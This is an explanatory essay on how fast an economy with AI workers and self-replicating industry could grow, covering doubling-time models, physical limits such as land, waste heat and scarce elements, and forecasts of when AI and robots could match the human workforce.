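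Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy curve relating robot costs to production, so they looked at related industries. Production has to double between 1 and 2.5 times to halve costs in hardware, and between 2 and 10 times in energy. They conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. Their list also includes 3 doublings for the whole economy and 0.2 for computer chips, but those two figures come from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on how much research effort progress requires, not how much a factory has produced.

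Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each one after that takes 20 per cent less time than the last. The total time for all the doublings is:

**1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 years**

| Doublings completed | Time since the start | Size compared with the start | Length of the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 2 times | 10 months |
| 5 | 3.4 years | 32 times | 4 months |
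| 10 | 4.5 years | about 1,000 times | 39 days |
| 20 | 4.9 years | about 1 million times | 4 days |

The five-year total depends on the assumed rate of learning. It would converge on two years if the growth rate doubled with every doubling in size, and on nearly eight years if the growth rate took five doublings in size to double.

An economy on Earth would hit a physical limit before it could double infinitely many times. A good solar panel in a sunny place delivers about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Covering all the world's land with such panels would yield about 6,000 terawatts, compared with the 18 terawatts the world uses now. If energy use rose in step with output, today's economy could double about eight times before it ran out of land. In the example, those doublings would take just over four years, and by the end each would take about two months. An automated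 sector that started with 1 per cent of the world's energy use could double 15 times, and by then a doubling would take about two weeks.

### Why the acceleration might fade earlier

Growth could slow long before it reached a physical limit, as Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* points out for AI and the chips it runs on. Some industries are likely to learn faster than others. Companies have made few robots so far, so cumulative production can double many times in a few years. The world has already made so much steel that doubling the total would take far longer, and steelmaking would therefore move along its experience curve much more slowly. Cheaper robots alone would barely speed up growth in Binder's automated economy, so steel, power stations and machine tools would also have to become easier to make.

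For some materials, there is little room left to improve energy efficiency. Chemistry sets a minimum amount of energy for turning ore into metal, and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* reports that the best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice that minimum. The ratio has barely changed in decades. Titanium production is much further from its minimum, but every attempt to replace the current process has failed.

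Delays also matter more as growth speeds up. Suppose an economy would double in a year if new equipment started work immediately. If the equipment takes two months to enter service, the economy still doubles in only about 13 months. But if engineers cut the cost of building everything by a factor of 32, the economy would double in 11 days without the delay and 36 days with it. Halving costs again would shorten the 36 days only to 27. Much faster growth would then have to come from faster construction and transport.

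AI could do a lot of research on all these problems. Binder expects his assumption of fixed technology to fail within a few doublings, when AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason is that industry can already grow by adding machines, so research only has to add to that growth. But physical research can involve long waits. One of Binder's battery designs needs a catalyst that lasts a year, and researchers have shown it working for only hundreds of hours.

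### Could machines multiply like flies?

Davidson and Hadshar call their third stage nanotechnology, and the podcast calls it atomically precise manufacturing. Tiny machines would assemble products, including copies of themselves, from very small pieces. Small machines can work faster partly because they have more surface for their weight, so they take in material more quickly, and because their parts move shorter distances. An engineer commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimated that a self-copying machine shop built at a fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks, compared with about a year for a full-size shop staffed by people. Shrinking the machines contributed most to the gain, but round-the-clock operation and less durable equipment also helped. Some processes, such as heating in ovens, don't speed up in the same way.

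Davidson and Hadshar use living things to estimate how fast the smallest machines might multiply. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build anything complicated. Fruit flies have brains and can double their numbers in days under ideal conditions. Rats take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that machines might eventually double in days or weeks, which they describe as an upper bound on speed.

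Some readers thought the flies' speed should be a lower bound, so that advanced machines could at least match it and might be much faster. Evolution doesn't necessarily find the fastest possible design, and vehicles can go faster than cheetahs.

Neither reading is reliable, because a fly copies much less than an industry would have to. It feeds on fruit that a tree has already grown and doesn't have to build mines, power lines or chip factories. An industrial system that must copy all its equipment could take longer to reproduce than a fly, even if it is very well designed. Fast breeding in animals shows that complex things can reproduce in days when food is plentiful, but it doesn't establish a bound in either direction on how fast industry could copy itself.

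Binder rejects algae, which grow even faster and can double every couple of hours, as a model for an economy because they can't generate electricity, form large stable structures or send energy over long distances. He instead calculates how fast a solar power system could double. His design, the one with the ten-day energy payback, uses a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, with batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line. If nothing else were needed, the system could double in seven days. Including the energy to build the factories raises this to 13 days, and waiting for factories and materials raises it to 16. Across four versions of the design, the minimum doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, even with a delay of up to twelve days each time materials move between steps.

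These figures come from an energy calculation for a design that nobody has built. Binder relied on the AI model Claude to help design the system and size the factories, and he doesn't claim that whole economies could grow this fast. Robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains and may be harder to speed up. Tiny machines would face the same limits if they had to store power overnight or send it across a country. If they could do everything on the spot, Binder can't rule out a doubling time of several days on energy grounds, but this doesn't show that such machines could exist. When sharing *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, Vasco Grilo commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little information about how likely it is.

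### Heat and materials

Almost all the energy an economy uses ends up as heat, which the Earth must radiate into space. DSHR's Blog (2026) discusses this as the "Kelvin Limit", one of five limits on the growth of AI data centres proposed by Nachtrieb and Smith. Fossil fuels and nuclear fusion add heat that wouldn't otherwise reach the Earth's surface. Solar panels mostly use energy that was arriving anyway, although dark panels on pale desert absorb more of it than the sand would.

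A fusion-powered economy using 1,000 terawatts, about 55 times today's energy use, would add roughly 2 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. That is close to the warming effect of all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. If energy use rises in proportion to output, the economy would reach that level in fewer than six doublings. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) argues that waste heat grows in strict proportion to the scale and speed of computation. This is true for a given type of chip, but more efficient chips could do more computation for the same heat.

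Some elements would run short sooner. The table compares what Binder's solar design would need with known reserves, in millions of tonnes.

| Element | For 100 terawatts | For 1,000 terawatts | Known reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | 0.19 at most |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 6.3 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 6 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 980 |

Reserves can grow, because they include only deposits that companies can mine profitably now. Companies could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost, and panels might work without caesium. The copper figure is more worrying than it looks, because it covers only the power system, not the motors and wiring that would use the electricity.

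The arithmetic for land, heat and ore is fairly reliable, but the assumption that energy use will grow in proportion to output is a guess. If each unit of output needed only a tenth of today's energy, the economy could double about three more times before it reached the same limits on land and heat.

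## How much does a larger effective workforce raise economic growth?

Ten times as many workers don't automatically produce ten times as much. Output also depends on capital, meaning the machines and buildings that people work with, and on technology. Economists often combine them in a formula like this one, with the weights that Erdil and Besiroglu use:

**output = technology × capital^0.3 × labour^0.7**

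If the effective workforce grows tenfold while capital stays the same, output rises only about fivefold. It rises tenfold once there is ten times as much capital too. The speed at which capital can catch up is:

**growth of capital = share of output invested ÷ capital per dollar of yearly output − wear**

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy in which people invest 20 per cent of output, each dollar of yearly output requires $2.50 of capital, and 5 per cent of the capital wears out each year. Capital therefore grows by 3 per cent a year. If people invested twice as much, it would grow by 11 per cent a year at first, but the labour bottleneck would then slow this growth.

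When machines can do the workers' jobs, the supply of workers no longer limits growth, and a higher rate of investment can raise growth permanently. Growth still depends on how much the machines cost. To grow by 30 per cent a year, an automated economy would have to invest 87.5 per cent of its output if it needed $2.50 of capital per dollar of output, but only 35 per cent if it needed $1.

### An early model of machine labour

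The economist Robin Hanson (1998) announced an early model of this change in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. The full paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, counts human and machine workers as one supply of labour. In the model, nobody uses computers to replace people while computers are expensive, and wages rise with output. Once computers are cheap enough, investors buy as many machine workers as will pay for themselves.

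In Hanson's model, the economy settles at a steady growth rate:

**growth = (technology growth + human weight × population growth + computer weight × fall in computer prices) ÷ (1 − weight of other capital − computer weight)**

Hanson gives human labour a weight of 0.25, ordinary computers 0.02 and all other capital, including education, 0.5. Technology improves by 1 per cent a year, the population grows by 1.5 per cent, and computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous fall of about 35 per cent a year. Before machines can replace people, growth is:

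**(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3 per cent**

Afterwards, the weight of human labour moves to computers:

**(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45 per cent**

World output then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Cheaper computers now lower the cost of labour as well as computing, and people can use extra output to buy more of almost every input. If customers still want humans to do some jobs, and those jobs keep a weight of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months.

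The model leaves out some things that would slow growth. It assumes that investors can build machines instantly, that machines never wear out, and that computer prices keep halving however many computers people buy. But Hanson also holds the rate of technological progress fixed, which he considers conservative. In a version where technology improves with experience, moving less than a twentieth of labour's weight to computers cuts the economy's doubling time from 16 years to just over one. Moving slightly more makes growth accelerate without limit. Because such small changes alter the result so much, the model can't give a reliable growth rate.

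### Ten times the cognitive labour

Hanson's machines can do any job, including physical ones. Suppose instead that AI increases only cognitive labour, and that output depends equally on cognitive and physical labour. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which makes each a poor replacement for the other, output is:

**output = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ cognitive labour + 0.5 ÷ physical labour)**

The table starts with one unit of each kind of labour and one unit of output, and assumes capital keeps pace. With an elasticity of 1, output is the square root of the product of cognitive and physical labour.

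| Cognitive labour | Physical labour | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 | Unlimited |
| 10 | 2 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical labour is 0.5, an economy with ten times the cognitive labour has already gained most of the output that more cognitive labour can add. Doubling physical labour at that point raises output from 1.8 to 3.3, a higher level than any further increase in cognitive labour alone could reach.

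If the effective cognitive workforce grew 4.6-fold a year, as fast as the world's capacity to run agents has grown recently, output would grow by 64 per cent in the first year, 16 per cent in the second and less than 4 per cent in the third. In practice, growth would start more slowly, because AI workers would at first be a small addition to the human ones. After the third year, output would grow only as fast as physical labour. A robot fleet that added 1 per cent to the physical workforce would add about 1 per cent to output.

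With an elasticity of 1, more cognitive labour could keep raising output on its own. Hanson makes this more favourable assumption when he divides the economy into many types of job. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks, and at that value unlimited cognitive labour would raise output in the example by only 35 per cent. Neither model includes an estimate of the elasticity between cognitive and physical labour. That elasticity may change over time, since engineers can redesign products and buildings to need less manual work.

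### From computing power to growth

Hanson also took the falling price of computers as given. Epoch AI's growth model, described in *GATE* (2025), calculates how much an economy should invest in AI and what it would get in return. One module converts investment into effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. A second determines which tasks that compute can automate and how many digital workers it can supply. The third calculates total output, part of which pays for the next round of investment.

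GATE arranges all the economy's tasks from easiest to hardest. Users choose how much compute it would take to automate everything, and at what fraction of that amount automation starts to spread. If it starts at a ten-thousandth of the full amount, each tenfold increase in compute automates another quarter of the tasks that people did at the beginning. If it starts at a hundredth, each tenfold increase automates half.

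The number of digital workers is different for every task:

**digital workers on a task = compute running the task ÷ compute needed to match one person**

The number of digital workers a chip can support depends on the task and on how much training the model has had for it. Harder tasks need more compute per worker. If matching one person at a task takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, an economy that devotes 10²¹ FLOP/s to the task has a million digital workers doing it. A model with too little training for the task may still manage it by using more compute. If it needs ten times as much per worker, the economy has only 100,000 digital workers for that task. Past a certain point, extra compute no longer helps, and people have to keep doing the task.

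The third module combines the tasks with an elasticity below 1, so the tasks that AI can't do limit output. How much they limit it depends on where the replaced workers go. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of tasks in unlimited quantities, and the elasticity is 0.5. The economy's total labour input then rises tenfold if people can't change jobs, and a hundredfold if they all move to the remaining tasks. GATE lets users choose either extreme. By default everyone moves at once, which the paper acknowledges may be too optimistic.

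The model economy in Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* reinvests over a fifth of its yearly output in AI, even when investors are unsure how much AI can automate. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the best level of investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, 50 times OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project. In the default scenario, the world economy grows by 23 per cent in 2027, according to the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Epoch AI concluded from its simulations that explosive growth might happen in a wider range of circumstances than it had thought.

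These figures show what an ideal planner would do, and real investors are doing much less. Epoch AI puts investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4 per cent of American output in early 2026. Either investors are missing an extraordinary opportunity or the model overstates AI's profitability. Epoch AI leans towards the first explanation, pointing out that the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, much of which could go to AI after full automation. Investors may still be right to hold back if they doubt that full automation is close, or expect competitors to capture most of the gains.

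The most important limitation for estimating growth is that GATE doesn't distinguish between cognitive and manual tasks. In the model, enough compute will automate any task, whether or not anyone has built the robots. According to the paper, physical work probably needs its own formula, but there are no good measurements on which to base one. GATE also leaves out shortages of training data and legal limits on automation, but it may underestimate growth because AI in the model never speeds up research outside AI.

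### How much do the remaining tasks matter?

The argument for explosive growth depends partly on that missing research. With Erdil and Besiroglu's constant returns to scale, doubling all the inputs only doubles output. If the extra researchers also improved technology by 20 per cent with each doubling, output would be multiplied by 2.4, and the next doubling would come sooner.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined both sides of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. According to Jones and Tonetti, the paper found that explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, but that bottlenecks may hold growth back. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much growth would increase before machines could do everything, and how long that period would last.

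Jones and Tonetti call the remaining tasks weak links. If AI does some tasks in unlimited quantities and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of:

**(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))**

Here *s* is the share of the economy's spending that goes on those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so unlimited software would raise output by only about 2 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti assume that all cognitive labour accounts for a third of the economy. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, unlimited cognitive labour would raise output by less than 20 per cent.

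That estimate assumes the replaced office workers do no other work. If they all took physical jobs and doubled the labour there, the same method would give a gain of about 48 per cent. If capital then doubled as well, output would be about 2.4 times its starting level. The weak links still prevent unlimited growth, but the gain is much larger than in the estimate without job changes.

History provides some support for the weak-links view. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have missed out on at least 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023.

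However, the estimate relies on ChatGPT's judgement of which tasks companies had automated in each year. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic". They find that machine productivity grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than worker productivity. If automation spread half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

Two simulations use these estimates. In the first, automation continues much as it has across American business. Growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

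Even in the slower future, growth eventually reaches 19 per cent a year if the share of tasks done by people keeps shrinking towards zero. That figure depends on one number, the strength of the feedback from growth to further growth, which is 0.95 in this simulation. At 0.9, long-run growth would be 9 per cent a year, and at 1 or above it would accelerate without limit. Estimates from past data are too uncertain to tell these cases apart, so the simulation is more useful for showing how slowly growth might change than for predicting its long-run rate.

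Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth can't speed up much until AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), in the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation much earlier than Jones does and so predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Past automation is reasonable evidence about machines that engineers had to design for one task at a time, but weaker evidence about an AI that could learn most of the remaining tasks within a few years.

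Some economists expect even less from AI in the near future. Jones and Tonetti report that Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise annual productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points over the next decade. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of the choices behind that estimate and put the increase at 0.7 points. After ten years, productivity would be at most 1 per cent higher than without AI on Acemoglu's estimate, and about 7 per cent higher on theirs. Neither is close to explosive growth, but a ten-year forecast doesn't show what would happen if machines could later do all work.

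### What human work is worth in compute

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that AI can do every kind of work if it has enough compute. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand or become ever more valuable for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, can stay the same size without slowing the rest of the economy.

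As compute becomes abundant, machines take over all the bottleneck work, though people may still help with it. If every task is a bottleneck, output is eventually:

**output = output per unit of compute × (compute + compute needed to replace the human workers)**

Suppose an economy has 900 units of compute and 100 workers, and one unit of compute can replace one worker. People then contribute 10 per cent of output. If compute grows tenfold, the total rises from 1,000 units to 9,100 and the human share falls to about 1 per cent. Each worker is as productive as before and still earns as much as one unit of compute, but almost all the new income goes to the owners of the chips.

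The world is still far from that point if we compare AI compute with the human brain. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per person, 3.5 billion workers are equivalent to 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s. The 15 million H100-equivalents in the world in January 2026 would add less than 2 per cent to that, even if they all ran at peak speed.

Wages in Restrepo's model level off, whereas in Hanson's they fall as fast as computer prices. Restrepo argues that workers as a group must earn at least as much as before AI, because they could form a separate economy without it and produce what they used to. His argument holds only if labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. Workers in a separate economy would also need land and energy, and might have to outbid the automated economy for them.

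Once machines do all the bottleneck work, output grows at the same rate as compute. If AI also does scientific research, growth is faster:

**growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1 ÷ β)**

β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If compute grows by 20 per cent a year and β is 2, output grows by 30 per cent. Growth is fast but steady, so Restrepo concludes that automating science need not cause a singularity.

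That conclusion depends on assuming that compute grows at a constant rate. If a richer economy built chips faster, as it can in GATE, compute could grow faster as output rose. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also criticise this assumption in *Discussion*, their published comments on Restrepo's paper, but they worry more that compute will grow too slowly. The performance of ordinary microprocessors improved by 52 per cent a year in 1994–2003, but by only 4 per cent a year in 2015–2018. Chips like those used for AI have kept improving for longer, although Thompson and colleagues expect them to meet the same physical limits.

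A study of computer vision found that people would remain cheaper than AI for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year. The price of reaching a given score on Epoch AI's benchmarks has fallen much faster, but it doesn't include the cost of fitting a system into a workplace.

Thompson and colleagues think Restrepo doesn't need to assume that AI does every job. In their view, growth can continue if AI does only a set of jobs whose output can expand indefinitely. This is also a reply to the weak-links argument, because the tasks that stay human may be supplementary.

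But many of the bottlenecks are physical. Restrepo's examples include feeding and sheltering people, maintaining infrastructure and delivering goods. He assumes that computers can control whatever machines this work requires, and where necessary he counts energy as part of compute. His model therefore leaves out any shortage of robots. In the two-labour example, such a shortage would limit output to twice its starting level, no matter how many chips the economy had.

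## When would the economic transition become large?

Growth models describe what an economy does once it has a given supply of machine labour. To turn that into a date, you need three numbers: how many machine workers exist now, how many would be enough to matter, and how fast their number grows. If growth is steady:

**years = ln(target ÷ present number) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)**

### From millions of AI workers to billions

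One possible target is the number of people who work. The International Labour Organization expects 186 million people, or 4.9 per cent of the labour force, to be unemployed in 2026 (UN News, 2026). That implies a labour force of about 3.8 billion, of whom roughly 3.6 billion have jobs.

In October 2025, Denain and colleagues estimated that OpenAI could run 7 million digital workers. If that number grew 2.6-fold a year, like the world's AI computing power, it would match the human workforce after:

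**ln(3.6 billion ÷ 7 million) ÷ ln 2.6 = 6.5 years**

That would be in 2032. If the world's capacity to run agents kept growing at its recent rate of 4.6-fold a year, getting there would take 4.1 years. Li and Bye start from a later date and a much larger number. They estimate that the chips made by the end of 2027 could run agents for as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees work. From there, reaching 3.6 billion would take 1.1 to 3.4 years, depending on the starting number and the growth rate.

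The first calculation covers only OpenAI's chips. The world had the equivalent of 15 million H100s in January 2026. If 44 per cent of that compute had gone to inference, as at OpenAI, and had supported workers at the same rate, it could have run about 96 million AI workers. At 2.6-fold annual growth, that number would reach 3.6 billion in late 2029.

The 4.6-fold annual growth Li reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* probably won't last, because much of it came from one change of chip generation. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, a GB300 has eight times the agent capacity of an H200, while Nvidia's next chip should have about 2.2 times that of a GB300. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier. At 3.3-fold annual growth, going from 7 million to 3.6 billion would take 5.2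 years.

Large errors in the starting number shift the date of the transition by relatively few years. A tenfold error moves it by 2.4 years at the slower growth rate and 1.5 years at the faster one. Even the nearly 100,000-fold gap between the highest and lowest estimates of workers per chip would move it by only 7.5 to 12 years.

All these dates depend on the uncertain assumptions that AI can fully substitute for people and that growth continues without a break. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that exponential growth in AI computing can continue until 2030, but the first calculation requires it to continue until 2032. And if AI can't do every job by the time there are enough chips, the transition will be delayed until AI improves. Companies would keep building chips in the meantime, so a later transition could be more abrupt.

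Growth could become very fast before machine workers outnumbered human workers. If the machine workforce grew 2.6-fold a year, about 830 million machine workers would be enough for the effective workforce to grow by 30 per cent over the following year. At 4.6-fold growth, about 330 million would be enough. In either case, the machine workforce would reach that size about a year and a half before it matched the human workforce.

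### Robots start further behind

Denain and Rivière expect factories to be able to make 1.5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, if a surge in demand begins at the end of 2027. If production rises smoothly until then, the total number built will be about 2 to 8 million. The table shows when robots would match the labour of the 2.6 billion people who don't do knowledge work, assuming each robot does the work of one person.

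| Robots at the end of 2030 | Number doubles every year | Number doubles every three years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 2039 | 2056 |
| 2 million | 2041 | 2062 |

Binder calculates a doubling time of roughly one year for a fully automated economy. Denain and Rivière found an average doubling time of three years for current production of all kinds of robots. If each robot did only a quarter of a person's work, the world would need four times as many robots, which would add two years at the faster rate and six at the slower one.

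Converting existing factories could speed this up. 80,000 Hours suggests that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could instead produce 100 million to 1 billion human-sized robots a year. Making 2.6 billion robots would take less than three years at the higher rate and 26 years at the lower rate, by which time many of the first robots would have worn out. But today's supply of precision reducers is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, so the converted factories couldn't reach even the lower rate until that supply grew.

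The assumption that one robot replaces one person is also far from true today. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* estimates that only about 10 per cent of the humanoids made in 2025 went into real-world use. Most of those projects were small trials that depended on subsidies, strategic investments or partnerships with suppliers.

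### Plenty of thinkers, too few hands

The world has roughly a billion knowledge workers. If the number of AI workers grew from OpenAI's 7 million, it would reach a billion between early 2029 and the end of 2030. Robots would match the rest of the workforce eight to twelve years later if their number doubled every year, and 25 to 33 years later if it doubled every three years.

During that gap, companies could get almost any amount of analysis, design or programming, but would still compete for electricians and builders. The shortage of these workers would make robots very profitable, so companies would put much of their new cognitive labour into designing and building them. The gap could therefore be shorter than we would expect from today's trends in robot production.

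Binder modelled the start of such a build-out using a 71-sector version of the American input-output tables. In the model, a planner divides each industry's output between consumption and new capacity. Binder tried a range of assumptions about how much people value consuming now over growing faster later.

The model starts when AI can do all the work that people do, including controlling robots. At first, high demand for machinery and builders makes physical goods more expensive. Total output takes several years to double, because today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but few of the machine tools needed to build robots. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in the next two, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

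If total output followed the same path as electricity, it would first double in four years, growing 19 per cent a year, and then double again in two, growing 41 per cent a year. Growth would therefore pass 30 per cent, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, about four years after the start. If output then doubled every year, it would reach ten times today's level a little more than seven years after the start. That fits Binder's view that an automated economy could give everyone a wealthy American's standard of living within about a decade.

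Real investors would probably take longer than Binder's planner, because they can't coordinate every industry and may build too much of one thing and too little of another. Denain and Rivière, who examined factories and parts in more detail, think humanoid production is unlikely to exceed 15 million a year within three years of a surge in demand.

### If AI speeds up AI research

The timing formula uses a fixed growth rate, but AI workers could raise that rate by doing AI research. Tom Davidson explored this in an early "compute-centric" model of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from doing some cognitive work to doing all of it. The model linked the pace of automation to growth in computing power and software efficiency.

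According to 80,000 Hours, Davidson later estimated (in 2025) that once AI took over AI software research, it would most likely make three years of progress, and possibly as many as ten, in a single year. Better software has recently let the same chips run more than three times as many AIs each year. Three years of such progress in one year would multiply the number of AIs by 27, turning 10 million digital workers into 270 million.

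In the first timing calculation, a 27-fold gain would reduce the wait from 6.5 years to 3.1. Making ten years of progress in one year would multiply the AI workforce about 59,000-fold, so a workforce of 7 million would exceed the human workforce within that year. Both cases would make cognitive labour plentiful sooner, but neither would directly produce more robots, so the gap before physical automation could widen.

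Some evidence suggests that the acceleration has begun. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that AI progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast. METR cautioned that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal, and Anthropic dropped one planned check before METR had reached conclusions on it. A doubling in speed while people still direct the research also doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating without them.

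### A model of human employment

*If it can be done by AI, it probably will be*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents an interactive model of cognitive jobs. The model divides tasks into five levels of difficulty: routine, standard, complex, expert and frontier. Users choose what share of the tasks at each level AI can do now and what share it will eventually do, and the model moves from the first share to the second along an S-shaped curve. Users also choose how quickly employers adopt AI, how much computing power is available, and how much extra work customers want when prices fall.

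Employers in the model use AI for any task it can do more cheaply than a person. People who lose work can move to harder tasks only if they have the ability. By default, 20 per cent of workers can do expert work and 5 per cent can do frontier work.

The results vary widely with the settings. In one scenario, human employment in cognitive jobs is 28 per cent below its baseline in 2030, although wages have risen for the harder tasks. In a slower scenario, AI does about a seventh of work hours in 2030 and most of them in 2040, yet there is still full employment and wages have kept rising. In the fastest, almost no human cognitive workers remain by 2034. In another, there are no job losses until the late 2030s.

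Computing power rarely limits automation in these scenarios, and the author concludes that it would do so only if many very valuable tasks required enormous amounts of it. For example, under the default settings, an hour of routine work takes 100,000 tokens and an hour of standard work takes 1 million, the two ends of the METR range, while an hour of frontier work takes 10 billion. At these rates, the 19 trillion tokens a day that Denain and colleagues estimated for OpenAI could replace 24 million routine workers but only about 240 frontier researchers.

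The author chose most of these token figures by intuition and describes the model as an aid to thinking rather than a forecast. Seb Krier of Google DeepMind made the more basic objection that economists disagree about whether tasks can be separated in this way. If one badly done step ruins the whole product, the steps that still need people become more valuable as AI takes over the others. People would then be harder to replace until AI could do every part of their jobs.

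### Why some people expect decades

Binder points out that nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Forecasts of the date also change quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025, then praised them as "alien tools" two months later.

Two studies listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* give mixed evidence about AI progress. Denain and Barry found strong evidence that it had sped up on three of four measures. But Ou and Burnham found that leading models didn't improve at a board game over 30 attempts and scored far below expert players. AI that can't learn from practice would be hard to use in many jobs, however cheap chips became.

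Even capable technology can take a long time to spread. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as a source of power in the American economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* AI use is still shallow. In a March 2026 poll by Epoch AI and Ipsos, half of American adults had used AI in the previous week, but only about 6 per cent were heavy users, according to InfoCom's *Ένας στους πέντε εργαζόμενους αναφέρει αντικατάσταση εργασιών από την AI* (2026). But near-daily use has more than doubled, Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October 2026.

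Binder replies that AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains, and that people have adopted generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet. This argument is more convincing for a complete digital employee than for today's agents, which companies must reorganise their work to use.

The effect of slow adoption depends on whether it limits the share of available AI labour that employers use or how fast their use can grow. If employers used a constant tenth of the available AI labour, the transition would become large 1.5 to 2.4 years later. If they could increase their use by only 50 per cent a year, going from 7 million workers to 3.6 billion would take more than 15 years. At 25 per cent a year, it would take 28. Different assumptions about this growth rate explain many of the disagreements between people who expect the transition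 to take years and people who expect it to take decades.

Weak demand could also hold back growth, because people who lose their jobs may be unable to buy what the machines produce. 80,000 Hours replies that wages would initially rise in the remaining jobs. It adds that more than half of Americans have a net worth above $100,000 and would quickly become multimillionaires, and that taxes and welfare would support the rest. This is less convincing for poor countries. UN News reports that nearly 300 million workers earn less than $3 a day, and few of them can own many shares in AI companies. Robots would also replace these workers last, because a robot that costs $2 an hour to run is more expensive than they are. A target of 3.6 billion therefore includes many jobs that employers would have little reason to automate early.

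Governments could slow the transition too, although Binder doubts that they could stop it. Companies would build in another American state if one banned the robots, and even a ban by both the United States and China would leave every other country to stop. But chips are easier to control than robots, because most of them are in a few places. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that since 2022, 72 per cent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, so an agreement between those two governments would cover most of the hardware in use today. Local opposition could also slow the transition. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* describes protests in many communities over the effect of data centres on the environment, electricity prices and water.

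A shortage of money may limit the growth of computing power before a shortage of chips does. The amount of computing power a dollar buys has been rising by about 30 per cent a year, so computing power can grow 2.6-fold a year only if spending doubles every year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. After five more doublings it would be about $32 trillion, nearly two-thirds of the world's total wages. Investors would spend that much only if a large share of those wages were already going to AI instead of workers.

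Electricity poses a similar problem. AI data centres use about 1 per cent of the world's supply, according to 80,000 Hours. If that use doubled every year, it would exceed the world's current electricity generation within seven years. More efficient chips would delay this, and electricity generation quadruples in six years in Binder's build-out. But that build-out begins only after AI can replace human workers, so it can't supply the power needed to reach that point.

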